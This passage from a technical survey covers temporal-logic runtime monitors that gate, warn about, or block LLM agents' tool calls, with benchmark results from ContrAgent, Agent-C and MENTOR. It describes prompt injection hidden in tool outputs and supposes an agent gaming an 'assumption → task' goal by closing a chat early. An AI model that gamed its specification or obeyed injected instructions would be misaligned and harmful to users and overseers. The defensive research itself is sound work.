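The software can also settle an open duty itself. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes contracts in which the software releases the agent's payment if the agent proves that it has reached the agreed goal, or terminates the contract and refunds the client if the deadline passes first. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent has 30 days to book three nights and obtain a visa, with €300 held until then. Neither party can leave the contract open by doing nothing. However, the parties have to state the goal and the fallback formally in advance, and the fallback may be a poor substitute, since a refund doesn't provide the trip. A good substitute exists for the refund agent, because the software could send a standard confirmation whenever a session closes without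 one.

Finally, the company can carry the duty into the next session. This is straightforward with progression, which rewrites the rule after each event. After the second lookup, the remaining formula is F confirm ∧ R. If the monitor saves this formula and starts the customer's next session with it instead of R, the two sessions get the same verdict as one long trace. A confirmation in the second session then reduces the formula to R again.

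The monitor has to store these formulas and match them to the right customers, and the next agent has to be told about the duty, since storing a formula in the monitor doesn't inform the agent. If the customer never returns, the duty stays open indefinitely and no session counts as a violation. Rules about the next event cause problems when they carry over. If a session ends with a refund, the logging rule requires the first event of the next session to be a log entry. If the company records the start of each session as a separate event, as suggested earlier for empty sessions, that event would break the rule before the agent could act. The version of the rule that requires the next tool call to be a log entry avoids this problem.

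### Deadlines

A deadline lets a monitor detect a missing confirmation before the session ends. "Confirm every refund within two events" is

G(refund → X(confirm ∨ X confirm))

In the refund session, the refund is at position 2, so the confirmation has to come at position 3 or 4. Position 3 is a lookup, so if position 4 is not a confirmation, no later event can satisfy the rule, and the monitor can immediately report a permanent violation.

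If the session closes after position 3, the agent has used only one of its two events. Whether it has broken the rule depends on whether both next operators are strong or both are weak:

| The session | Strong next | Weak next |
|---|---|---|
| is still open after the second lookup | currently violated | currently satisfied |
| has closed after the second lookup | violated | satisfied |
| continues with another lookup | permanently violated | permanently violated |
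| continues with a confirmation | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |

Strong next means "within two events, and before the session ends". Weak next means "within two events, if the session lasts that long". As with the logging rule, a company that wants the rule to cover every refund needs strong next.

The strong version is equivalent to the weak version combined with the ordinary confirmation rule. If at least two more events follow a refund, the weak version requires a confirmation within the first two. If the session ends sooner, the confirmation rule requires a confirmation before the end, which is within the deadline. A monitor can therefore use the weak version to detect missed deadlines during the session and check the confirmation rule when the session closes.

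AgentLTL has a predicate for deadlines, WithinSteps(refund, confirm, 2). If a session ends early without a confirmation, the predicate is false, as is the formula with strong next. Unlike the formula, it measures only from the first refund, so it can be true even if later refunds are never confirmed. Also unlike the formula, it is false in a session without any refund, as is AgentLTL's Before. During the session, AgentLTL treats the predicate as enforceable only once the two steps have passed.

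A deadline in minutes works differently because time passes even if the agent does nothing. *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) extends the three views of truncated traces to events with timestamps. Suppose the agent pays a refund at 14:00, must confirm it within an hour, and crashes at 14:20. The rule still holds in the weak view because the deadline had not passed at the last recorded event, but it fails in the neutral view because no confirmation was recorded. If the record continues past 15:00 without a confirmation, the rule fails in all three views.

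A confirmation can also arrive after the deadline. Orzechowski and colleagues let a late success complete the task but keep the missed deadline on record, so a task verified after recovery remains distinct from one fulfilled on time. The refund agent's monitor can do the same with two rules, the ordinary confirmation rule and one that adds a deadline. If the agent confirms at position 5, the deadline rule stays permanently violated, while the ordinary rule becomes currently satisfied. If the agent never confirms, both rules are violated when the session ends.

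## Which violations can a monitor prevent, and which can it only report?

To prevent a violation, a monitor has to read an event before it takes effect. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) separates three uses of a monitor on this basis. In runtime verification, the monitor only reports a verdict. In runtime adaptation, it reacts after a violation, for example by suspending the agent's access to the refund tool. This prevents further unapproved refunds but doesn't recover the money already refunded. In runtime enforcement, the monitor sits between the system and the outside world and prevents the violation.

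An enforcing monitor should be sound, meaning that the events it lets through always obey the rule, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't change runs that already obey the rule. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor can enforce the approval rule by refusing every tool call.

### Monitors that can only halt the run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a system's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

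1. The monitor sees a single run, so the rule must classify each run without reference to others. This already excludes some security policies. Whether a program leaks a secret, for instance, depends on what it would have done with a different secret.
2. The monitor doesn't know whether the run will continue. If the events so far violate the rule as they stand, the run might stop there, so the monitor must halt it before it gets that far. But this also cuts off every continuation. If some continuation would have satisfied the rule, the monitor has stopped a run that could have been acceptable. The rule must therefore be one that no continuation can repair.
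3. The monitor can halt a run only after finitely many events, so every violating run must have a violating prefix.

Together, these conditions mean that every violating run has a prefix that no continuation can repair, which is the definition of a safety property.

The confirmation rule fails at the second step. An agent that stops after "lookup, approve, refund" violates the rule, but one that goes on to send a confirmation satisfies it. A halting monitor can either block the refund, which also prevents every refund that would have been properly confirmed, or allow it and risk that no confirmation follows.

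Schneider has a similar example about a seller who must serve a customer who has paid. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but it cannot make the seller serve the customer, because the seller can stop. Likewise, a halting monitor can enforce the logging rule with weak next, but not with strong next, which also requires the log entry to exist.

A monitor that can only halt the agent cannot enforce some safety properties either. "Confirm every refund within an hour" is permanently violated once an hour passes without confirmation, and halting the agent does not prevent the hour from passing. Schneider points out that a limit on the number of steps avoids this problem, because a halted system takes no more steps.

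### Monitors that withhold or insert actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), give the monitor more options. Their edit automaton can suppress an action that the program attempts, and can insert actions on the program's behalf. By combining the two, it can hold back a doubtful sequence of actions, pretend to the program that they have happened, and release them once the sequence as a whole obeys the rule. For the confirmation rule, this works as follows:

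| The agent attempts | The monitor releases | Still on hold |
|---|---|---|
| lookup | lookup | nothing |
| approve | approve | nothing |
| refund | nothing | refund |
| lookup | nothing | refund, lookup |
| confirm | refund, lookup, confirm | nothing |

If the session ends before the confirmation, only "lookup, approve" has reached the outside world, and the rule holds. If the confirmation arrives, exactly the events the agent chose reach the outside world. The monitor is therefore sound and transparent, although the rule isn't a safety property.

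For runs that always end, edit automata can enforce any rule that the empty trace satisfies, provided a program can decide whether a given finite trace satisfies the rule. This excludes F greet because the empty trace violates it, so a monitor that has nothing acceptable to release cannot comply by releasing nothing.

For runs that may go on forever, Ligatti and colleagues show that it is enough to add the further condition that an infinite run satisfies the rule exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. They call such rules infinite renewal properties, and the confirmation rule is one of them. If the agent confirms every refund, the trace keeps returning to a point where no confirmation is due. If one refund stays unconfirmed forever, every prefix from that refund onwards violates the rule.

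A rule that requires a separate confirmation for each refund number is not a renewal property. Consider an agent that always pays the next refund before it confirms the previous one:

refund(1), refund(2), confirm(1), refund(3), confirm(2), …

Every refund is eventually confirmed, but after the first event at least one refund is always awaiting confirmation, so the monitor would never release anything. Ligatti and colleagues give the same counterexample with resources that a program opens and closes.

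The properties a monitor can decide are therefore not the same as those it can enforce. For example, an edit automaton can enforce the confirmation rule, even though no prefix of an infinite trace decides it. *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, by Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, characterizes both sets of properties within one classification.

The method requires the monitor to hold back an action while the agent continues as if it had run, which is often impossible with tool calls. In the table, the agent needs the result of its second lookup, but the monitor has not yet run that lookup. The agent also writes its confirmation before the payment has gone through, so the customer may receive a false confirmation if the payment fails. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that needs a reply to an email. The monitor can't get the reply without sending the email, and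 can't take the email back afterwards. Actions whose effect depends on when they run are also hard to postpone, and a monitor can't insert an action that needs a secret key it doesn't have.

Basin and colleagues (2012) refine Schneider's result by dividing actions into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. In the refund session, the monitor can prevent a refund, but it can only observe that the customer has left or that an hour has passed. It can therefore enforce "no refund after the customer withdraws the request", but can only report a breach of "the customer must stay until the confirmation arrives".

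### Testing a call before it runs

Monitors for LLM agents usually work as gates. In Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent, the gate provisionally adds the proposed call to the trace and computes the verdict. If the call would permanently violate a rule, the gate rejects it and removes it from the trace. Otherwise, the tool runs.

Suppose the agent has made one lookup and now proposes a refund. The provisional trace is "lookup, refund", which permanently violates the approval rule, so the gate rejects the refund. The trace goes back to "lookup", where the rule is currently satisfied. If the agent then obtains an approval and proposes the refund again, the gate lets it through. If the rejected refund had stayed in the trace, the rule would remain violated and the gate would reject every later call, including the request for approval.

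The same test gives different results for the three rules:

| Trace so far | Proposed call | Rule | Verdict with the call added | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lookup | refund | approval | permanently violated | rejects |
| lookup, approve | refund | confirmation | currently violated | allows |
| lookup, approve, refund | lookup | logging | permanently violated | rejects |
| lookup, approve, refund | lookup | confirmation | currently violated | allows |

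A gate would have prevented the second lookup in the refund session, and the agent could still have logged the refund.

The gate is enough to enforce a rule that is a safety property on finite traces. Every violation of such a rule is permanent, so if the gate rejects every call that would cause one, the rule holds whenever the session ends.

The gate never acts on a missing confirmation. No call makes the confirmation rule permanently violated, since a confirmation could always follow. The violation is also an omission, and the gate can only reject calls the agent proposes. A stricter gate that rejected every call that leaves a rule currently violated would reject all refunds. The reminders and the block on closing the session, described in the previous section, act on the end of the session instead.

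A gate also needs its verdict before the call runs. As an earlier section explained, a monitor that rewrites formulas may recognize a permanent violation some events late, after the gate has already let the harmful call through. The delay matters little for a report written after the session.

### When every call was allowed and the agent is still stuck

A gate that checks one call at a time can let an agent walk into a dead end. Suppose the company keeps the logging rule with weak next, G(refund → Xʷ log), and adds a rule that the agent must open a ticket before it logs anything:

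(¬log) W ticket

The agent performs "lookup, approve, refund" without opening a ticket, and all three calls pass. A log entry would now break the ticket rule, and any other call, including one that opens a ticket, would break the logging rule, so the agent can only stop.

A monitor for the conjunction of the two rules doesn't detect this problem in advance. Stopping after the refund satisfies both rules, so the joint verdict at that point is "currently satisfied". With strong next, the agent isn't allowed to stop after an unlogged refund, so the joint rule becomes permanently violated at the refund. A gate with a joint monitor then rejects the refund until the agent has opened a ticket, while a gate with separate monitors would still allow it.

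Schneider defined his monitors to halt the system rather than merely notify it, because some safety policies leave a system with no acceptable next step. Halting never breaks a safety rule, but it leaves the customer's request unfinished.

Other dead ends depend on another person. Suppose the agent may send a confirmation only after the customer has given an email address:

G(refund → F confirm) ∧ ((¬confirm) W address)

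The agent pays the refund first and asks for the address afterwards. If the customer never answers, confirming the refund breaks the second part of the formula, and leaving it unconfirmed breaks the first. Even a joint monitor allows the refund, whichever next operator the other rules use, because some continuation still satisfies the formula. That continuation depends on the customer's answer, which the agent can't supply itself.

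### Treating the environment as an opponent

To avoid such dead ends, a program has to determine what the agent can guarantee whatever the customer does. LTLf synthesis does this by computing a strategy for the agent from a formula. It treats the run as a game in which the environment, here the customer, makes the moves that are worst for the agent.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces*, describe the standard method. A program translates the formula into a deterministic automaton and marks the accepting states as winning. It then adds every state from which the agent can reach a winning state against all possible moves of the environment, and repeats this until no more states qualify. In the example, four states matter:

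| Confirmation due? | Address known? | If the run stops here | Winning for the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | satisfied | yes, because it can stop |
| no | yes | satisfied | yes, because it can stop |
| yes | yes | violated | yes, because it can confirm |
| yes | no | violated | no, because the customer may never answer |

The first two states are accepting. The third is added in the next round, because a confirmation leads from it to the second, and the fourth is never added.

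A shield is a gate that uses this table to reject any action that would lead out of the winning states. It rejects the refund while the address is unknown and allows it once the address is known. The language model still chooses among the remaining actions. The shield can delay a legitimate refund, since many customers would have given their address anyway.

As *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* notes, an agent can satisfy safety rules just by staying among the winning states. That isn't enough for a duty such as the confirmation rule. In the third state, the agent could look up one order after another until the session ends and never send the confirmation, even though the shield kept it possible to do so.

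The answer also depends on who can end the run. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* and Camacho and colleagues both let the agent decide when to stop. If the customer can end the session at any moment and the agent cannot act afterwards, the third state is no longer winning, because the customer might leave right after the refund. The shield would then reject every refund. The company could avoid this by letting the agent confirm by email after the chat, or by combining the refund and the confirmation in one tool call.

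Assuming that the opponent may do anything is often too pessimistic. If the company also requires the agent to pay the refund at some point, no strategy can guarantee success, since the customer may never supply the address. Assuming that customers eventually answer makes the task possible again. But Camacho and colleagues warn that a careless formula of the form "assumption → task" lets the agent succeed by making the assumption false. For example, the agent could close the chat before the customer replies. The assumption should therefore constrain the customer only while the agent leaves them a chance to answer.

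Building the automaton takes the most computation because its size can be doubly exponential. Solving the game then takes time proportional to the number of states. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* therefore presents a method that builds the automaton step by step from the initial state and stops as soon as it can determine the winner. In the paper's experiments, this method performed best overall, though other tools solved some problems that it did not. For an LLM agent, accurately describing the possible moves of customers and tools may be a harder task.

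### Predicting likely violations

A monitor can base its predictions on an estimate of what usually happens instead of assuming an opponent. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that learns this estimate from earlier runs. It describes each moment of a run by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often one combination of facts follows another and uses the counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the chances of the next state depend only on the current state.

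If the training runs contain nᵢ transitions out of state i, and nᵢⱼ of them lead to state j, ProbGuard estimates the probability of that step as

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

where kᵢ is the number of states that could possibly follow i. The added 1 keeps a possible step from getting probability zero merely because no training run contained it. From these numbers, a model checker computes the probability that the run will never reach an unsafe state. ProbGuard intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold. In one example, the robot is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on, the estimate is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, so the monitor warns the agent.

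For rules with a deadline, ProbGuard runs the Markov chain together with a small automaton that counts down the remaining steps. A company could use the same method to predict whether its agent will confirm a refund in time, while the gate could only show that the confirmation was still possible.

But the monitor also interrupts runs that would have gone well. Wang and colleagues measured this in a driving simulator whose software doesn't use an LLM. A higher threshold makes the monitor stricter. The table shows how early the monitor predicted a collision in one left-turn scenario, and how often it raised an alarm in scenarios without a violation.

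| Threshold | Warning before the collision | False alarms in safe scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.34 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.76 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 23.87 seconds | 100% |

The early warning at 0.7 is of little use, because at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. Some violations were easier to predict. In a yellow-light scenario, the warning came 15.84 seconds before the violation at all three thresholds.

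Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak model. The monitor either ended the run or added a warning to the model's prompt:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| end the run | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| end the run | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| end the run | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
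| end the run | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest threshold, ProbGuard reduced unsafe runs by 38 percentage points by ending runs, but it also reduced completed tasks by 49 points. Part of the safety gain came from the agent doing less. The predictions still helped moderately, because ending runs at random until only 21.4% were unsafe would have left about 31% of tasks completed, compared with 41% under ProbGuard.

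The estimates come from 30 recorded runs per task, but Wang and colleagues calculate that a formal guarantee of their accuracy for the household robot would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The model also leaves out anything its yes-or-no facts don't record. If they don't record whether an approval has occurred, an approved and an unapproved refund look the same. Past frequencies are also a poor guide when an attacker deliberately chooses inputs the agent has never encountered. Synthesis does cover this case through worst-case reasoning if its model of the environment includes the attacker's moves.

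### Choosing a response

How a monitor should respond depends on how certain the verdict is and on whether the action can be undone.

Blocking the call suits exact rules such as the approval rule, because a permanent violation of such a rule is certain. ContrAgent sends the agent a message that names the contract, explains the rejection and, where possible, suggests what to do instead, such as checking the policy first. The agent can then correct its course, unless it has reached a dead end.

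A warning leaves the decision with the agent. ProbGuard's warning includes the rule, the current state and the step that makes a violation likely. Warnings suit predictions, because a false alarm does little harm if the agent can carry on. In the household test, the agent completed far more tasks with warnings than when the monitor ended runs at the same threshold, but more than five times as many runs were unsafe. A warning is too weak for a refund that the agent certainly must not pay, because the agent can still pay it.

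The monitor can also replace the call with a safer one, which ContrAgent terms redirecting. This works well if the company knows a good substitute, such as a request for approval in place of an unapproved refund. But the agent has to learn about the change. If the monitor silently reduces a refund from $50 to the permitted $42, the agent will tell the customer that $50 is on its way.

Asking a person makes sense when the rule leaves room for judgment or the action is irreversible. The call has to wait for an answer, so the company needs a default in case nobody replies. The facts behind the call may also have changed by the time someone answers.

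Ending the run reliably prevents further calls by the agent and never breaks a safety rule, but it leaves any open duties unfulfilled. If the danger permits, the monitor should first let the agent fulfill them or have other software do so.

All these responses work best before the tool runs, but some rules concern the result of a call, which doesn't exist until the tool has run. ContrAgent can check a result and withhold it from the agent, but Xiao and colleagues point out that this doesn't undo what the tool has done. Withholding a confidential document keeps its contents from the agent, but if the tool has issued a refund, withholding the receipt doesn't recover the money and may lead the agent to conclude that the refund failed and issue another.

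## How well do temporal monitors keep LLM agents to their rules?

A gate that computes every verdict correctly can still be of little use, because its formulas may miss part of the company's policy or the agent may give up when a call is blocked. Experiments with LLM agents therefore measure both how often an agent keeps the rules and how often it finishes its task. In live experiments, the monitor supervises a working agent, which can react to each block. Other experiments replay recorded runs through the monitor. These show what the monitor would have caught, but not how the agent would have responded.

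### A gate, a prompt and a second model

The simplest way to make an agent follow a policy is to put the policy in its prompt. A second language model can also judge every proposed call. Xiao and colleagues compared both methods with ContrAgent in live runs on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven domains, including a bank, a hotel and a library. Each task has an operating procedure that either permits or forbids what the customer wants. "Success" is the share of permitted requests that the agent completes, and "safety" is the share of forbidden requests that it doesn't carry out. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and worked on 40 tasks per domain, in three trials.

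| Condition | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure and no guard | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The prompt and the second model prevented most violations, but they also stopped many requests that the procedure allowed. The prompted agent's completion rate for permitted requests fell from 87% when the procedure had one or two constraints to 18% when it had ten or more. With ContrAgent, success stayed at or above 77% and safety at or above 92%, whatever the number of constraints.

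With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the safety of prompting dropped from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. Prompting works only if the model follows the prompt, whereas ContrAgent's gate computes its verdict from the trace. The gate can't complete the task for the agent, though, and ContrAgent's success rate fell from 90% to 68% with the weaker model.

Xiao and colleagues compiled the contracts from the benchmark's structured procedures, so the test shows what a gate can achieve when its formulas closely match the policy. A company that starts from a prose document would first have to deal with the translation errors described earlier.

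Even with these procedures, the contracts caught only about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs when Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models. False alarms were rare, occurring in fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models. Giving the monitor perfect information about whether the forbidden action had succeeded raised the catch rate by just 0.3 percentage points, so the misses came mainly from missing rules. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, the contracts caught 55% of 95 recorded unsafe runs. The 98% from the live test may therefore not hold for other samples of tasks.

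The replays also suggest that SOPBench only partly tests temporal rules. For every model, at least 74% of the violations that ContrAgent caught concerned values and thresholds, such as an amount above a limit. A check on a single call can catch some of these if it has the right data.

Two of the paper's three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, the company whose open-source runtime was the starting point for ContrAgent's code. They have a stake in the result, so independent replication would be valuable.

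### Regenerating a forbidden call

ContrAgent rejects a finished call and sends the agent a message. Agent-C, the system that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present, intervenes while the model is still generating the call:

1. The model generates the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C adds this call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a first-order formula.
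3. A solver, Z3, checks whether some continuation of the trace satisfies all the rules.
4. If so, the tool runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call, goes back to the point before the tool's name and has the model generate another one.

After a set number of failed attempts, an error message replaces the call. Going back like this requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers usually don't give, so Agent-C repeats the whole request for their models. With the small open model Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 37% of retail tasks when Agent-C repeated the request and 42% when it went back. Repeating the request also used more tokens.

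Since the Z3 solver checks all the rules together, Agent-C can detect conflicts that separate monitors miss. But no solver can decide every first-order formula, so Agent-C gives Z3 two minutes and runs a call only if Z3 finds the formula satisfiable. It therefore also rejects any call whose formula Z3 can't decide in time.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C live on τ-bench, in which a language model plays the customer. They ran 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with three trials of each. The comparison included the rule language AgentSpec and DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether an agent follows a written policy. Each cell in the table gives the share of runs that kept to the policy, then the share that also completed the task.

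| Model | Guard | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 38% / 26% | 35% / 17% |
| | DynaGuard | 77% / 10% | 69% / 17% |
| | AgentSpec | 84% / 37% | 79% / 39% |
| | Agent-C | 100% / 53% | 100% / 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93% / 77% | 70% / 42% |
| | Agent-C | 100% / 80% | 100% / 44% |
| GPT-5 | none | 92% / 71% | 71% / 38% |
| | Agent-C | 100% / 74% | 100% / 43% |

Agent-C's 100% scores should be expected if its formulas express the policy correctly, because it never runs a call that they forbid. The fact that the agents also completed more tasks is more informative. For the two commercial models, though, the increase was only two to five points, and part of it may come from how completion is measured, since a run that breaks the policy doesn't count as completed. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C. Agent-C was also slower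 than an unguarded agent, taking 480 seconds per ordinary task with Qwen3-32B compared with 333.

AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, works event by event. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check and a response, such as blocking the call. For the approval rule, the trigger would be a refund and the condition would check earlier events for an approval. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) confirm in *MENTOR* that AgentSpec's rules can use earlier calls and their results.

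An AgentSpec rule can therefore enforce a precondition, but its author has to program the search through the history, which the operators in a temporal formula already define. Kamath and colleagues add that AgentSpec checks only the events so far and can't query the data that the tools store. Agent-C can query that data, so its rules can require, for example, that a refund go to the original payment method even if the trace doesn't mention that method.

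### When blocking makes an agent worse

Blocking doesn't always help. Elkoussy and Perez tested AgentLTL live with seven models on twelve workflow templates. A typical task tells the agent to fetch a list of numbers, process even and odd ones with different tools, and add up the results. The tools do simple arithmetic and have meaningless names like "tool_a", so the agent can't rely on general knowledge. Each template has five difficulty levels, and the agent made six runs at each level, for 360 runs per model and setting.

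In the first setting, the agent ran without interference. In the second, "block-and-warn", AgentLTL blocked any call that broke a rule and sent a warning, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. In the third, AgentLTL ended the run after three violations of the same constraint. Each cell shows the average compliance score, from 0 to 1, and the share of correct final answers.

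| Model | No intervention | Block-and-warn | Forced termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.62 / 33% | 0.72 / 30% | 0.62 / 28% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.79 / 51% | 0.96 / 91% | 0.88 / 50% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.87 / 43% | 0.83 / 40% | 0.80 / 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 / 56% | 0.87 / 79% | 0.53 / 33% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.91 / 99% | 0.90 / 84% | 0.94 / 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 / 94% | 0.82 / 71% | 0.74 / 64% |
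| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 / 83% | 0.89 / 77% | 0.72 / 60% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models but lowered the share of correct answers for five. Average accuracy still rose by about two points because Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. Elkoussy and Perez write that forced termination was the worst setting for four models, but in their detailed results it was worst for three models by compliance and for five by accuracy.

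Forced termination hurts because an agent whose run has ended can't correct its mistakes. Elkoussy and Perez say they have no general explanation for why a block with a warning also hurts, but their figures suggest a partial one. They derived the rules from a reference solution for each task, and most violations concerned the order of calls. Without intervention, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order but answered 94% of the tasks correctly. The tools keep no state, so swapping two independent calls doesn't change what they return. With block-and-warn, the model passed 66% of the order checks but answered only 71% of the tasks correctly. The blocks probably interrupted many working solutions.

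The agents immediately repeated a blocked call in only about 2% of cases, so the option to insist did little to protect good solutions from unnecessary rules. A company should therefore be careful about turning its usual way of working into a formula. Issuing a refund before approval does harm, but it may not matter whether the agent looks up the order or the customer first.

A correct block can also leave an agent stuck if the agent can't find another way to proceed. In one of Anand and colleagues' tasks, the user asks for a business-class flight, but the manual allows only economy. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and five runs ended with no flight booked. In another task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches, because it misapplied a rule about asking the user for confirmation. The agent repeated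 the same three calls until its budget ran out.

### Training on the compliance score

A company can train a model to follow procedures instead of correcting the agent during its run. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 300 simplified tasks. Their compliance score made up half of the reward, while correct answers and similarity to the reference solution each made up a quarter.

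| Test | Correct answers before → after | Compliance before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow patterns absent from training | 8% → 46% | 0.63 → 0.80 |
| Familiar patterns, new tool names | 23% → 62% | 0.65 → 0.77 |
| Full benchmark | 13% → 57% | 0.56 → 0.78 |

On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from about 51 to 9, because the untrained model had often repeated calls without making progress. The gains on new patterns and names suggest that the model learned more than fixed sequences of calls. The trained model still failed every task that combined nested loops with branching.

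The experiment doesn't show how much the temporal rules contributed, since training also rewarded correct answers and similarity to the reference solution. Training also doesn't replace a gate, because it makes a model less likely to pay an unapproved refund but doesn't block the payment.

### The evidence on duties

Most of these results concern rules that a gate can enforce by refusing a call. Safety on SOPBench means that a forbidden request doesn't go through. The τ-bench policies that Kamath and colleagues discuss are preconditions, such as identifying customers before showing them an order. AgentLTL's constraints do require some calls, but its gate doesn't enforce pure "eventually" rules, which are only checked in the final score. High compliance in these tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent would complete a required action, such as sending a confirmation.

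Agent-C's language can express such duties. Its predicate After(refund, confirm) requires a confirmation after every refund. When the agent tries to stop, the solver checks whether the trace may end there. If a confirmation is missing, Agent-C marks the end of the run as an error. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally obeys all the rules. The proof doesn't cover runs that end in an error, so it can't guarantee that the agent will fulfill its duties.

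Other systems check only what has already happened. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which uses temporal logic to verify an agent's plan in advance, describes a system called TemporalGuard that applies past-time temporal logic to the conversation so far. This works well for the approval rule. For the confirmation rule, such a check can show that a confirmation is still missing, but the violation becomes final only when the conversation ends.

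Anand and colleagues test duties most directly. Their system, MENTOR, uses LTLf with strong next and treats the run as a game against the environment, like the synthesis method in the previous section. For each state of the game, it computes which calls would break a rule or make a later violation unavoidable, and blocks them. It also computes which calls would bring the agent closer to fulfilling an open duty, and suggests them. After every permitted call, it reminds the agent of any duties still open.

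To finish, the agent must make a special "done" call, which MENTOR blocks while the agent still has a duty to fulfill. In one task, the agent must scan a piece of software before installing it and archive the scan report before finishing. In the main tests, agents could make up to 40 calls, and MENTOR stopped blocking "done" after 25, so an agent that couldn't fulfill a duty could still end the run.

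Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as solved only if all five runs succeeded. The live results for two commercial models were:

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | with MENTOR | Haiku 4.5 alone | with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

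The share of solved tasks rose in all eight comparisons. With 43 to 57 tasks per domain, the standard errors are five to eight points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. The tasks come from MANTRA, a benchmark that the same four researchers built.

These figures combine the effects of blocking, suggestions, reminders and the refusal to finish. They show that, together, these measures help agents complete procedures that include duties, but not how much the handling of duties contributes. A useful experiment would switch off only the refusal and count how many duties the agents left open.

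MENTOR also relies on language models for two steps. Claude Opus 5 translated the manuals into formulas, and compliance fell when weaker models did the translation. During the run, another model turns the task description and free-text tool results into propositions. MENTOR checks only tool calls, so Anand and colleagues don't consider it suitable for tasks in which the agent has to talk to people. It would need an extension to monitor a customer-service agent.

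### Results from recorded runs

Xiao and colleagues also tested ContrAgent on three sets of recorded runs. The first came from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a tool returns, such as an email or calendar entry. The contracts blocked a call with side effects if its target had appeared in a tool's output but not in the user's message, and wasn't among the targets the user's task needed. A check on the call alone couldn't apply this rule, because the rule depends on where the target first appeared.

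Across 22 models, attacks succeeded in 18.0% of the recorded runs. Contracts written without knowledge of the attacks reduced this rate to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. A second set of contracts reduced the attack success rate to 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues had extracted those contracts from the same attacks they were testing, so this result is little evidence of protection against new attacks.

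Other defenses were competitive with ContrAgent. On runs by GPT-4o, ContrAgent contracts written without knowledge of the attacks cut successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent would still have completed 71.8% of tasks when there was no attack. Using an LLM to remove unneeded tools beforehand let 6.8% of attacks succeed, with the same share of tasks completed. ContrAgent was faster, at 0.16 milliseconds per call compared with roughly 500.

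The replay also favored ContrAgent by drawing the list of legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a company wouldn't have. It counted an attack as stopped at the first block, although a live agent might have tried another route. Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some just distracted the agent or changed what it told the user, which a gate on tool calls can't prevent.

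R-Judge, the second set, contains 571 records of agents' behavior, 301 of them unsafe. ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe. Its F₁ score, the harmonic mean of these two figures, was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o as a judge and about 89% for humans. AgentAuditor, which uses a Gemini 2 model and a memory of earlier cases, scored higher. Xiao and colleagues wrote the contracts from R-Judge's own list of risks, which probably made the task easier. The unsafe records that ContrAgent missed were harmful because of what a text meant, which its predicates can't recognize.

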